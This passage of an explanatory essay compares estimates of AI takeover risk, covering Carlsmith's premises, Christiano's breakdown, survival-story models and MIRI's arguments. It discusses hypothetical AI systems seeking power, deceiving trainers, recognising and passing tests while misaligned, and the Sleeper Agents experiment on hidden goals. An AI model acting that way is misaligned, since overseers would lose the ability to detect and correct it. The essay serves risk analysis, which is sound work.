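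Although a chain can't tell us how to divide blame between its steps, we can use it to work out how much each step contributes to a disagreement between two reviewers, because the ratio of their totals is the product of the ratios at each step. Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's. Premise 3 contributes a factor of 5, premise 5 a factor of 2.7, timing a factor of 2.2, and the remaining premises together a factor of 2.6. Lifland's total is about 58 times Aschenbrenner's, and there premise 5 contributes a factor of 4 and premise 3 only 1.9. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner have almost the same total, but Garfinkel is mainly optimistic about how AI systems will turn out, while Aschenbrenner is mainly optimistic about how people will respond.

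Wallace and the engineer also reach the same total, 2%, for different reasons. Wallace thinks Carlsmith's APS systems will probably not be possible by 2070. The engineer thinks they almost certainly will be, and that aligning them will be hard, but that people will prevent a very costly failure. If such systems were certain to be possible by 2070, Wallace's total would rise to 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%. Most of the reviewers answered in 2021, so anyone who now expects such systems sooner would raise Wallace's total a lot and the engineer's hardly at all.

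The superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. They are far more optimistic about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% on their figures and 25% on his. They think alignment is more likely than he does to be a serious problem, but their total is lower because they expect most failures to stay small and people to contain the rest.

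### Reasons on the technical premise

Soares gives the highest figure on premise 3, the mainly technical premise, though he doesn't expect alignment to be exceptionally hard. He thinks researchers won't solve it in the time between the first capable system and somebody's careless or desperate deployment, so his figure depends a good deal on how he expects people to behave.

Garfinkel's 15% comes from doubts about the AI systems themselves. He finds instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. This is the hypothesis that planners with very different goals will seek the same means, above all power. He is also wary of how Carlsmith talks about an AI system's "objectives". Something like the International Space Station is the work of thousands of people with different skills, using many separate programs, not of one mind with one goal. If AI systems do science and engineering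 in a similarly modular way, analogies with human psychology may mislead, and keeping people in the loop becomes a more promising safeguard.

Carlsmith agreed that he would worry less if power-seeking appeared only in the interaction of many modest parts. But he replied that if developers have to train the basic components rather than write them by hand, much of the useful thinking probably happens inside those components, where the original problem could return. Garfinkel also said that the passage on why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his mind most. He found the argument about reckless deployment more persuasive than the one about technical difficulty, and his doubts about the technical argument largely explain his low total.

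Wallace, whose estimate is 30%, suspects that understanding an AI system's motives is closely connected with knowing how to build one. If he is right, developers couldn't easily learn to build such a system without also learning much of how to control it.

Justifying Thorstad's 0.1% takes a stronger reason than any of these. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for an AI takeover requires a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of its leading defenses establishes one. Carlsmith's case plausibly has a gap here. Even if power would be useful for most goals, a particular system that was trained against visible power-seeking and is limited in what it can do might not try to take it. Carlsmith has conceded that his section on the difficulty of practical alignment is more a catalog of challenges than a direct argument. But a gap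 in an argument is a reason to be unsure of its conclusion. To reach 0.1%, a reader would also need positive evidence that alignment will be easy. Nobody else in the table is close to that figure.

### Reasons on deployment and containment

Two of the reviewers disagree on premise 4 about how many people could cause a disaster. Lifland, who puts the premise at 90%, thinks Carlsmith's wording leads readers to ask whether a particular system would do great damage. He thinks the relevant question is whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system, which is much harder to achieve. The anonymous engineer, who puts the premise at 10%, objects to comparisons with climate change because many more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. The engineer also expects early failures to lead to corrections.

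The engineer's point about numbers applies well to building systems but less well to using them, since one company can supply the same system to thousands of customers, each of whom decides what to connect it to. Nanda adds that Carlsmith's account of deployment relies too much on people rationally weighing pros and cons and allows too little for bias. That would matter for blame, because a biased deployer can be reckless without choosing to take a risk.

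The disagreement on premise 5 is the best documented, because Aschenbrenner explained his 20% at length and Carlsmith answered point by point. Aschenbrenner sees society as a collection of badly behaved agents that hold one another in check, such as Amazon and China, which he treats as a power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. He argues that a misaligned system would appear in a world full of other AI systems, some of which people could use against it. Computing power is also physical, so a government could stop shipments of chips or bomb a data center. He also thinks people are already far too cautious about new technology. Regulators suspended a Covid vaccine over tiny side effects, and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately exposed volunteers to the virus, although this might have brought vaccines forward by six months or more.

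Carlsmith's main reply is that competition between AI systems doesn't help people who can no longer compete with any of them. Humans often oppose each other, but chimpanzees still have no power over humans. He imagines many systems, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website, that hold one another in check while humanity loses power. He also expects alignment failures to be correlated, because if nobody knows how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Training takes far more computing power than running a finished system, so a dangerous system might not need a large share of the world's chips.

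Kokotajlo and Soares both put premise 5 at 95%, because they think a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would very probably be able to permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith told Soares that he had some sympathy with this view and was considering a higher figure for the premise, which may help to explain why he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's answer about click-maximizing systems seems strong against the claim that rivalry alone will protect people. It is weaker against the claim that people will act early, and the superforecasters' 5% suggests that many careful outsiders find early action likely. It is hard to judge how much weight the 5% deserves, because these forecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved much sooner. Carlsmith gave that as one reason for not moving far toward their numbers. He also pointed out that their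 40% on premise 6 is largely an ethical judgment about how bad an AI takeover would be, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on that.

### Whether multiplying pushes the total down

Soares objects to the method as well as the numbers. People who feel unsure about a step tend to write something near 50%. Multiplying n such steps gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, so six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, almost regardless of the subject. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures. Soares suspects that the 5% comes more from the format than from the evidence, and he calls this the multi-stage fallacy.

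Multiplying is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps fully into account, which is hard to do. Suppose, as an invented example, that civilization is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each of six things goes wrong with probability 20% if it is competent and 80% if it isn't. Taken alone, each failure has a probability of 50%, and six of those multiply to 1.6%. But the real chance that all six happen is

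0.5 × 0.2⁶ + 0.5 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 13%

After five failures, civilization is almost certainly incompetent, so the probability of a sixth is close to 80%. Using 50% for each failure makes the estimated probability of all six eight times too low.

Carlsmith replied that some stories do have many parts. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. Leaving the parts out would hide how unlikely the story is. Where a common cause links several steps, he would rather name it and give it its own probability. He suggested fast AI progress and general incompetence as candidates. He doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how well the world responds.

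Carlsmith also offered a shorter version of the argument with three premises: APS systems become possible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones (35%), and the misaligned ones disempower humans to the point of existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, again about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter, because the shorter version isn't an independent estimate. Carlsmith says he tried to make his answers consistent across versions and had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises.

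A third version lists ways for things to go well and reaches a 95% chance of safety. Soares objects that any one item on this list is enough for safety, so uncertainty about the items pushes the total up. He would prefer a list of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. His example, which uses numbers that aren't his own, requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions fail. If it had a 30% chance of surviving in those cases, its overall chance would rise from 22.5% to about 46%.

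Soares also thinks the extra percentage point or two that Carlsmith allowed for catastrophes outside his premises is too little. These include a system that escapes even though nobody found it attractive to deploy, a system that somebody builds out of curiosity, and a world where alignment is easy but people still get it wrong. Most of these are failures of care, so Carlsmith's chain of premises probably undercounts recklessness more than technical difficulty, though he doesn't think the missing cases are anywhere near half of the total risk.

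Comparing the multiplied answers with direct estimates gives a rough idea of how large the bias is. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%, and he gives the multi-stage problem as one reason for the gap. Garfinkel's figures multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, and their direct estimate is 1%, although a product of medians needn't equal the median of people's products. In all three cases the direct estimate is higher, by a factor of about 1.5 to 5. The direct estimates aren't necessarily better, since someone making a single guess can overlook how many things have to happen. But the gaps do make Carlsmith's original 5% look more like a low estimate than a central one. Adding ten points to each of his first five premises would raise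 it to 12%.

But the objection can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares's total falls only from 77% to 69% when he uses six steps instead of three. Nearly all of the gap comes from his and Carlsmith's different beliefs about the premises, and would remain if neither of them multiplied probabilities.

### Counting ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question around and ask how humanity might live through the arrival of powerful AI. They describe four ways:

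- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight:* people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so.

They treat these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. To avoid counting the same rescue twice, they judge each layer on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Their analogy is a castaway who can leave an island on either of two companies' boats. To find the chance of rescue, we need the chance that the first company sends a boat, and then the chance that the second does if the first doesn't. If s₁ to s₄ are the four chances of success, worked out in this way, the risk is

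P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Layer | Chance it works if the earlier layers failed | Futures it saves | Futures still in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Alignment | 50% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Oversight | 30% | 12% | 28% |

The risk is 28%. It is still a product, so the multi-stage objection applies here too, and a forecaster who writes 50% for every layer gets about 6%. But skepticism about each story now raises the estimate instead of lowering it. Someone who distrusts speculative stories and gives each of Carlsmith's steps 10% would put the risk of his catastrophe at one in a million, but giving each survival story 10% would put the risk at 66%. A commentary on the paper, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025),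 describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for what would save it. Neither starting point is neutral, and a forecaster who gets very different answers from the two methods knows that at least one set of probabilities is wrong.

This model is useful for dividing blame because it gives a decision by society its own step. None of Carlsmith's premises is specifically about whether humanity would choose to stop. That possibility is spread over his figures for incentives, temptation, damage and containment. With the numbers above, raising the chance of a ban from 10% to 30% lowers the risk from 28% to 22%, while raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 70% instead lowers it to 17%. Cappelen and colleagues also give different advice for each. Hope for a cultural plateau is a reason to prepare to use AI accidents to win support for a ban, while hope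 for alignment is a reason to create conditions in which AI systems are content to coexist with people.

The separation is not clean, because the alignment figure describes only worlds where a ban has already failed, and in many of those worlds companies or countries will be racing. Suppose the forecaster thinks alignment would succeed 80% of the time in an unhurried world but 50% of the time in a racing one. Without a race, the risk would be 11% instead of 28%. Racing then causes 17 points of the risk, all of them inside the alignment figure. Oversight also mixes the two, since detecting a dangerous system is partly a technical problem and disabling a profitable one takes willingness.

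As in Gan's model, the credit depends on the order in which we consider the ban and alignment. If the two are independent and we consider alignment first, the ban saves 4.5% of futures instead of 9%.

Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stops at 2070. In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on their paper, Svarc notes that the paper's premises have to be read with that long period in mind. A ban is much harder to rely on over that long a period. If it had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 5% chance of lasting three thousand. A ten-year pause that gave researchers time to solve alignment wouldn't count as a cultural plateau, and would appear only as a higher chance of alignment. Cappelen and colleagues also use the long period to answer their critics, noting that even nation-states might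 cause an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years.

The paper's definition of doom also differs from Carlsmith's. It covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI systems hold political control and leave people considerable freedom in their private lives. It includes misuse, for example by terrorists, which Carlsmith left out. For the alignment layer to succeed, a system's goals must therefore stop it from destroying humanity even when somebody asks it to, so perfect obedience to its developers would not be enough.

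In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung thinks the four stories may not cover every good future. Many superhuman systems might exist and keep growing more powerful without limit. Neither kind of plateau applies to such futures, and some of them fit the other stories badly too. Aschenbrenner's world of rival AI systems that hold one another in check could be one of them. Any way of surviving that the four stories omit makes the calculated risk too high, just as any catastrophe that Carlsmith's premises omit makes his estimate too low. In principle, using both methods would give a lower and an upper limit on the risk, but only if both used the same end date and definition of catastrophe.

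## Christiano's breakdown of bad outcomes

Paul Christiano guessed the probabilities of the outcomes directly, whereas Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises, and Cappelen and colleagues multiplied the chances that four safeguards would fail. His method avoids the multi-stage fallacy, but readers have to work out for themselves what would cause each outcome. Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. In April 2023, after some people misread a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast, he published a fuller list, along with two distinctions that he thought often caused confusion.

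Christiano distinguishes dying from having a bad future, because AI systems could take over without killing everyone. He also distinguishes dying now from dying later, because humanity might survive the arrival of AI, but AI could speed up technological change so much that something else kills most people soon afterward. He wouldn't call such deaths "from AI", though he doubts the distinction is much comfort.

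### How the figures fit together

Christiano puts the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 percentage points are for a takeover by systems that humans build, before human mental work becomes basically obsolete. The other 7 are for cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter systems, and a takeover happens later.

Christiano gives a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete. Of those 20 percentage points, 11 come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He gives a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years, which is close to what other authors call an existential catastrophe. That total is made up of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for everything else.

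The three headline figures overlap, so nobody should add them together. The table sorts the 46 points so that each appears once.

| | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

The 11% for takeovers that most people survive comes from subtraction, which is valid only if takeovers happen within the ten years. Christiano thinks nearly all the takeover risk falls in that period. He expects some takeovers to leave people alive, mainly because the AI systems might care about humans a little.

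Of the 46 points, 24 (52%) involve no takeover. The largest part is the 15 points Christiano assigns to other failures. His examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, and making unwise commitments. He doesn't elaborate, but a dictator could, for instance, use obedient AI systems to stay in power forever. Governments could also agree on a division of resources, have machines enforce it, and find out too late that it was a terrible bargain.

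These failures can happen without unsolved alignment, and many don't involve reckless deployment either. The dictator's use of AI is misuse, but a society can make a foolish commitment even if every AI system is safe and every company is careful. About a third of Christiano's total therefore doesn't fit well into a debate about whether to blame alignment or deployers. One reader suggested that working on these failures might be a great opportunity because few people pay attention to them. Another replied that they are probably much harder to influence than takeover, because they would happen later, when superhuman AI labor was already plentiful.

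Christiano counts takeover first, then any additional mass death, then any other damage. If two countries fight a war with AI weapons and lose control of them, this counts as a takeover, even though people decided to fight the war. The share of bad outcomes without takeover could only be larger under a different rule, which makes its size more surprising.

Christiano's 46% total also counts every takeover as irreversible damage. He says a takeover needn't lead to an objectively terrible future, but he thinks it would be pretty bad in expectation. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave only a 40% chance that a loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Applying their figure to takeovers would lower the total to about 33%, and nearly three quarters of that would involve no takeover.

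### What perfect alignment would save

It's tempting to conclude that perfect alignment would remove 22 points and leave 24. But the worlds that avoid a takeover would still have to get through the wars, dystopias and bad commitments. On Christiano's figures, 78% of futures have no takeover, and 24 of those 78 points are bad anyway. If the rescued worlds faced the same odds, the risk without any takeovers would be

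24 ÷ 78 ≈ 31%

so perfect alignment would remove about 15 points. By the same reasoning, preventing all the failures without takeover would leave 22 ÷ 76, or about 29%, and remove about 17 points. The two reductions add up to 32 points, well short of the 46. The invented forecaster had the opposite problem, with reductions that added up to more than the total. Christiano's categories are separate dangers, and a world that escapes one can still run into the other.

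The 7% for takeovers by later generations of AI is particularly hard to assign to a cause. In those futures, humans built systems that didn't take over. The later failure could be technical, if the systems doing AI research were no better at aligning their successors than people would have been, or it could be a human decision to hand over the work too early.

The remaining 54% also includes bad outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) collects diagrams of the figures, and a reader objected to treating "good" and "irreversibly messed up" as the only options. The reader's example was an immortal dictator who uses AI to rule for a thousand years and then gives way to something better. That future isn't irreversibly ruined, but most people would accept a delay to avoid it.

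Another commenter under Christiano's list made a similar breakdown with a very different split. This person gave a 33% chance that events wouldn't fit any of the categories and, in the remaining cases, a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misuse. If neither happened, the commenter gave a 40% chance that AI systems would become able to take over the world before anyone solved alignment, though this might depend heavily on deployment decisions. That works out to 24% for takeover and 31% for all catastrophes, so takeover makes up more than three quarters of the total, compared with less than half for Christiano. The commenter thought the world was robust. Christiano agreed about extinction, but he thinks nothing comparable protects the world from takeover and the other failures.

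### Takeover with no effort to avoid it

Christiano told a reader that his 22% and 15% estimates were made on the assumption that people would try to prevent disaster. Another reader, who wanted to separate the technical question from the social one, put the probability of catastrophe at 95% or more if AI governance was absent or mostly ineffective. This reader thought that aligning very powerful AI would be harder than building it, so the outcome depended on whether governments and companies would react correctly. The reader was pessimistic about that, partly because of the worldwide response to Covid.

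Christiano was less sure that disaster was the default. He thought companies might solve the problem just by trying to make a good product, perhaps with modest concern from their employees and leaders. He first guessed that the chance of takeover was 50% with no policy effort, compared with 22% with the effort he expected. He later corrected this, because the 50% was for takeover by systems that humans build and should be compared with 15%. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover was more like 80–90%, provided nothing else went wrong first.

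| Takeover | No effort | Effort Christiano expects |
|---|---|---|
| By systems humans build | about 50% | 15% |
| By any generation of systems | 80–90%, if nobody ever tries | 22% |

So the response he expects removes about 35 percentage points of the risk from human-built systems, or 70% of it. This is much more informative than Carlsmith's premises, which were consistent with a no-effort risk anywhere between 5% and 49%. But Christiano doesn't estimate the risk that would remain with the best possible effort, so the remaining 15% can't be divided between unsolved alignment and reckless deployment.

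Christiano's published numbers are equally consistent with a best-effort takeover risk of 15% and one of zero. He wrote that someone confident that takeover was a real problem and hard to fix might reasonably double his figures. That fits a view in which the problem has a 50% chance of being real, and takeover happens only if it is. On that view, his no-effort figure of 50% means that a real problem always leads to takeover if nobody tries to solve it, and his expected-effort figure of 15% means that a real problem leads to takeover 30% of the time. In that 30% of cases, the problem might be so hard that nothing would have worked, which would make the best-effort risk 15%. Or a stronger response might always have worked, which would make the best-effort risk zero.

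The model also explains some of the gap between the reader's 95% and Christiano's 50%. The reader later clarified that the 95% assumed a response that was insufficient for however hard the problem turned out to be. If a small team could secretly build superintelligence with a few computer chips, for instance, a sufficient response would have to be enormous. Christiano instead assumed zero effort and left the difficulty open. In the simple model, zero effort is insufficient only if the problem is real, and takeover is then certain, so someone could accept both figures. The two disagreed about how likely the problem was to be hard. The reader felt pretty confident that it would be, while Christiano said he had very little idea. He was unpersuaded by the arguments that takeover was a strong default, and he had as little sympathy for people who were confident that the problem was unreal or easy.

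He listed three technical questions as open: whether AI systems would deceive their trainers, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, and how much intellectual work AI systems could do before they became able to take over. He didn't think current alignment research had much to do with his estimate. He also doubted that one careless company would be enough for a takeover. When another reader pointed out that many companies would be careless even if some were careful, he replied that it was unclear whether this mixture would lead to a takeover. Lifland's high probability for Carlsmith's fourth premise depends on the opposite view.

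### How much precision the figures can bear

Christiano warned that "no effort" wasn't "a fully coherent counterfactual" and called the ambiguity pretty serious, because it's hard to separate voluntary measures by companies from government regulation. In his version, companies still sell AI to police forces and armies, which use it to enforce existing laws and win wars, but governments pass no major new laws against AI.

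Christiano also said that his answers changed from day to day, so he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question, and that readers should treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. One way to apply this is to round every figure to the nearest of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, measured by ratio. The 22% with takeover and the 24% without it both become 30%, so his figures support the claim that the two are of similar size, but not a firm claim that most of the danger lies outside takeover. The 50% with no effort becomes 30%, and the 15% with expected effort becomes 10%. Effort therefore still reduces the risk by a factor of about three after rounding, though "35 points" is too exact. Christiano added that only the 15% had anything to do with his day job, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring even to that.

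### Karnofsky on surviving with little effort

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity could avoid an AI takeover even if it handled the problem badly, which he called "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding takeover above 10% even if the groups working on the risk hardly grew or gained influence and made no surprising discoveries. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on the technical problem. Christiano has also published a list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky.

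Karnofsky starts with AI systems at roughly human level, which he thinks might be either easy or extremely hard to align, depending largely on how they are trained. A system that learns from feedback on each step has less opportunity to learn deception than one rewarded only for the final result. Crude safeguards might also be enough at this level, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, or testing a system on deliberately difficult inputs to find its failures.

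If those safeguards worked, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and people could use them to work on safety. They might find a method of alignment that takes few resources and also works for smarter systems. They might show the danger so clearly that governments impose strict standards, or improve computer security enough to contain even very capable AI. Karnofsky compared the result to a bed net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria.

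Christiano considered three objections: AI might go from human level to far beyond it too quickly, even human-level AI might have ambitious misaligned goals, and a few misaligned systems could do enormous damage even when outnumbered. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. If each had a 50% chance, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be 12.5%. So his "above 10%" is compatible with finding every objection quite plausible, although one correct objection wouldn't guarantee a takeover.

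Karnofsky's claim is much weaker than Christiano's, which gave human-built systems a 50% chance of not taking over even if people made no effort to prevent it. It also isn't independent support, because Karnofsky said he relied heavily on conversations with Christiano. One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has since weakened. In 2023 he was reassured that developers trained the best models mostly by having them predict text, with tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He guessed that this would get worse. In September 2026, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can".

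### Christiano's figures in 2026

Christiano doesn't appear to have published an update to the full breakdown in 2025 or 2026. His recent figures cover only the loss of human control and, unlike his 2023 takeover figures, apply to specific time periods. In the September statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, assuming the response he expects. He again described these as subjective beliefs, not based on a model.

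In November he gave three lectures in Toronto. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, reports that he described the risk of a takeover within three years as "something like a coin flip" if AI companies build as fast as they can. This figure and the 15% from September resemble the 2023 comparison of 50% and 15%, but partly by accident. Full speed isn't the same as no effort, since a company can do plenty of safety research while racing. The 2023 figure of 50% also had no three-year deadline and covered the whole period until human mental work became obsolete, however long that took. Summaries that drop the deadline hide this difference. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives the message as a 50% chance of disaster if the world presses ahead as fast as it can.

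It's unclear whether Christiano's expected-effort risk rose during the autumn. In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) turned this into a headline figure in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But his September estimate of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio (a factor of 2.5 versus 4), so the remark is compatible with no change. He did have reasons to be more worried by then, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

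Christiano seems more pessimistic about the technical problem than he was in 2023. He now expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it. He told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow, and that the risk of takeover at full speed was significantly more than 10%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to takeover. He also thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

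Most of his advice, however, concerns the response. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him saying that AI development may already have reached the point where "our brakes are not good enough", and that developers should slow down until they are confident they could do so later. He is especially afraid that a rival will obtain the technology before the United States decides it is unsafe to continue, leaving the government to choose between continuing anyway and stopping while the rival goes on. Either better alignment methods or better security against theft would remove that dilemma. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he expects to take months, possibly six to twelve, according to Constantin. He admits that few people share this view.

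## MIRI's view that the technical problem decides the outcome

Karnofsky was arguing against the view held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for more than twenty years. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares think that if anybody builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everybody will die. They define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, including science and war. They think the usual kind of safety work will hardly change the risk, whereas Christiano thought in 2023 that the response he expected would remove most of the takeover risk from human-built systems.

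Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, from misalignment alone. He left out misuse because he was fairly optimistic that people competent enough to get past every other obstacle would then behave reasonably. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives its research leaders' probability of extinction as "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Both figures allow for some safety effort. Soares gives the odds he actually expects, and MIRI assumes only that there is no strong government response, so companies could still be doing a lot of safety research.

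### Why they expect careful developers to fail

Yudkowsky (2022) gives the fullest statement of the technical case in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of 43 points. He sets a low bar for success, and would accept a powerful system that could do some huge, useful engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he claims that nobody will discover the contents of that textbook in time, so his argument depends on a deadline that other people set.

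Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting its internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely, rather than by writing its goals directly. The score measures only behavior, so two systems with different aims get the same score if they behave the same way. Yudkowsky's main evidence that the aims can come out wrong is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more copies of their genes, but it produced people who like sugar and fat and who invented contraceptives. MIRI also gives the example of a trainer who uses a whip to teach a tiger not to eat him. The tiger learns to connect certain acts with the whip but doesn't come to want the trainer to live, and a cleverer tiger would see that killing him would get rid of the whip.

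Yudkowsky doesn't expect greater intelligence to repair this, because experience corrects a system's mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken goals. If a system misjudges how a bridge will behave, its predictions fail and training improves them, but training won't correct a slightly wrong goal that never lowers the system's score. So he expects abilities to carry over to new situations much better than good intentions do. A more capable system might know exactly what its developers want, and pass any ethics test they set, without wanting the same thing.

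Developers usually get AI systems to work by trial and error, but they can't let a system try to kill its operators and then penalize it. They have to train it while it's too weak to do much harm, and its good behavior has to last once it's strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), he and Soares put the threshold at the point where a system that tried to kill everyone would succeed. They compare such a system to a rocket, which engineers can test for years but can barely adjust after launch.

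Many alignment problems may also appear late. Yudkowsky suggests that without further knowledge, we might guess that about half of them would first appear after systems had begun to deliberately deceive their programmers. A fast jump in ability could bring many of them at once.

Deception also weakens the evidence from tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new system is as likely to be misaligned as aligned, that aligned systems always pass a test, and that the test catches 90% of misaligned ones. A pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 9%. If misaligned systems recognize tests well enough that only 5% are caught, a pass lowers it to about 49%. Developers could instead try to detect bad intentions inside the system, but Yudkowsky argues that training against the detector would partly improve the intentions and partly make them harder to detect.

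MIRI cites "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and reasoned, clumsily, about when to lie so that the company would release it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can hide a goal from its testers. Because the researchers planted the instructions on purpose, it is weak evidence that ordinary training will produce a goal that a model would hide.

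Together these arguments make a strong case that developers can't yet be confident a superintelligence would be safe. A probability above 90% also depends on the claim that a wrong goal is nearly always deadly. MIRI defends this claim by comparing goals to lottery tickets. Most tickets lose, because almost any goal would be easier to achieve with the land, energy and matter that people need to live. Not knowing which goal a system will get is therefore no reason to give humanity even odds. But training doesn't pick goals at random. Developers choose the data, much of it written by people, and discard systems that behave badly. That should improve the odds, though nobody knows by how much.

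The figure also depends on the assumption that a misaligned system would win. Under Soares's post, a commenter called titotal complained that Soares hadn't listed this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that evolution never selected human brains for science, and that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human Go after about three days of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint, not a proof. It's a weaker hint about conquest than about Go, since a program can easily play millions of practice games but can't practice taking over the world.

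### What is left for caution to do

The table uses invented numbers to compare a forecaster who shares MIRI's view with one who trusts careful developers. Both give a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence and think the builder is equally likely to be careful or reckless.

| | Thinks as MIRI does | Trusts careful developers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if a reckless developer builds it | 99% | 60% |
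| Catastrophe if a careful developer builds it | 95% | 10% |
| Total risk | 87.3% | 31.5% |
| Total risk if every developer is careful | 85.5% | 9.0% |
| Total risk if the chance of anybody building it halves | 43.7% | 15.8% |

If everyone were careful, total risk would fall by less than 2 percentage points for the MIRI-like forecaster and by more than 22 for the other. The MIRI-like forecaster's total risk is nearly the probability that somebody builds the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, where they write that "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest."

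People's choices also affect this risk, which vanishes if researchers solve alignment or if nobody builds superintelligence. If MIRI is right, no existing check could show that a superintelligence is safe, so anybody who builds one with current methods is reckless, however good their safety team. The MIRI-like forecaster could therefore attribute nearly all of the 87 points to either unsolved alignment or reckless deployment.

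Yudkowsky also thought that one careful developer couldn't avert disaster by stopping. He estimated in 2022 that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too, because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms spreads. He therefore thought the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned system. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, though he said he didn't advocate it. A system able to do that would also be able to kill everyone, so aligning a weaker, safer one wouldn't be enough. If the rivals were willing to wait, solving a much easier version of the technical problem might be enough.

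Soares's 2022 post is more explicit about the human part. He sorts the things that must go right into three groups, only one of which is mainly technical. In that group, researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. A leading organization must also have enough time, which probably requires a lead of several years or rivals that are all cautious and friendly. Finally, the organization must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, listen to staff who notice warning signs, and keep its technology from leaking.

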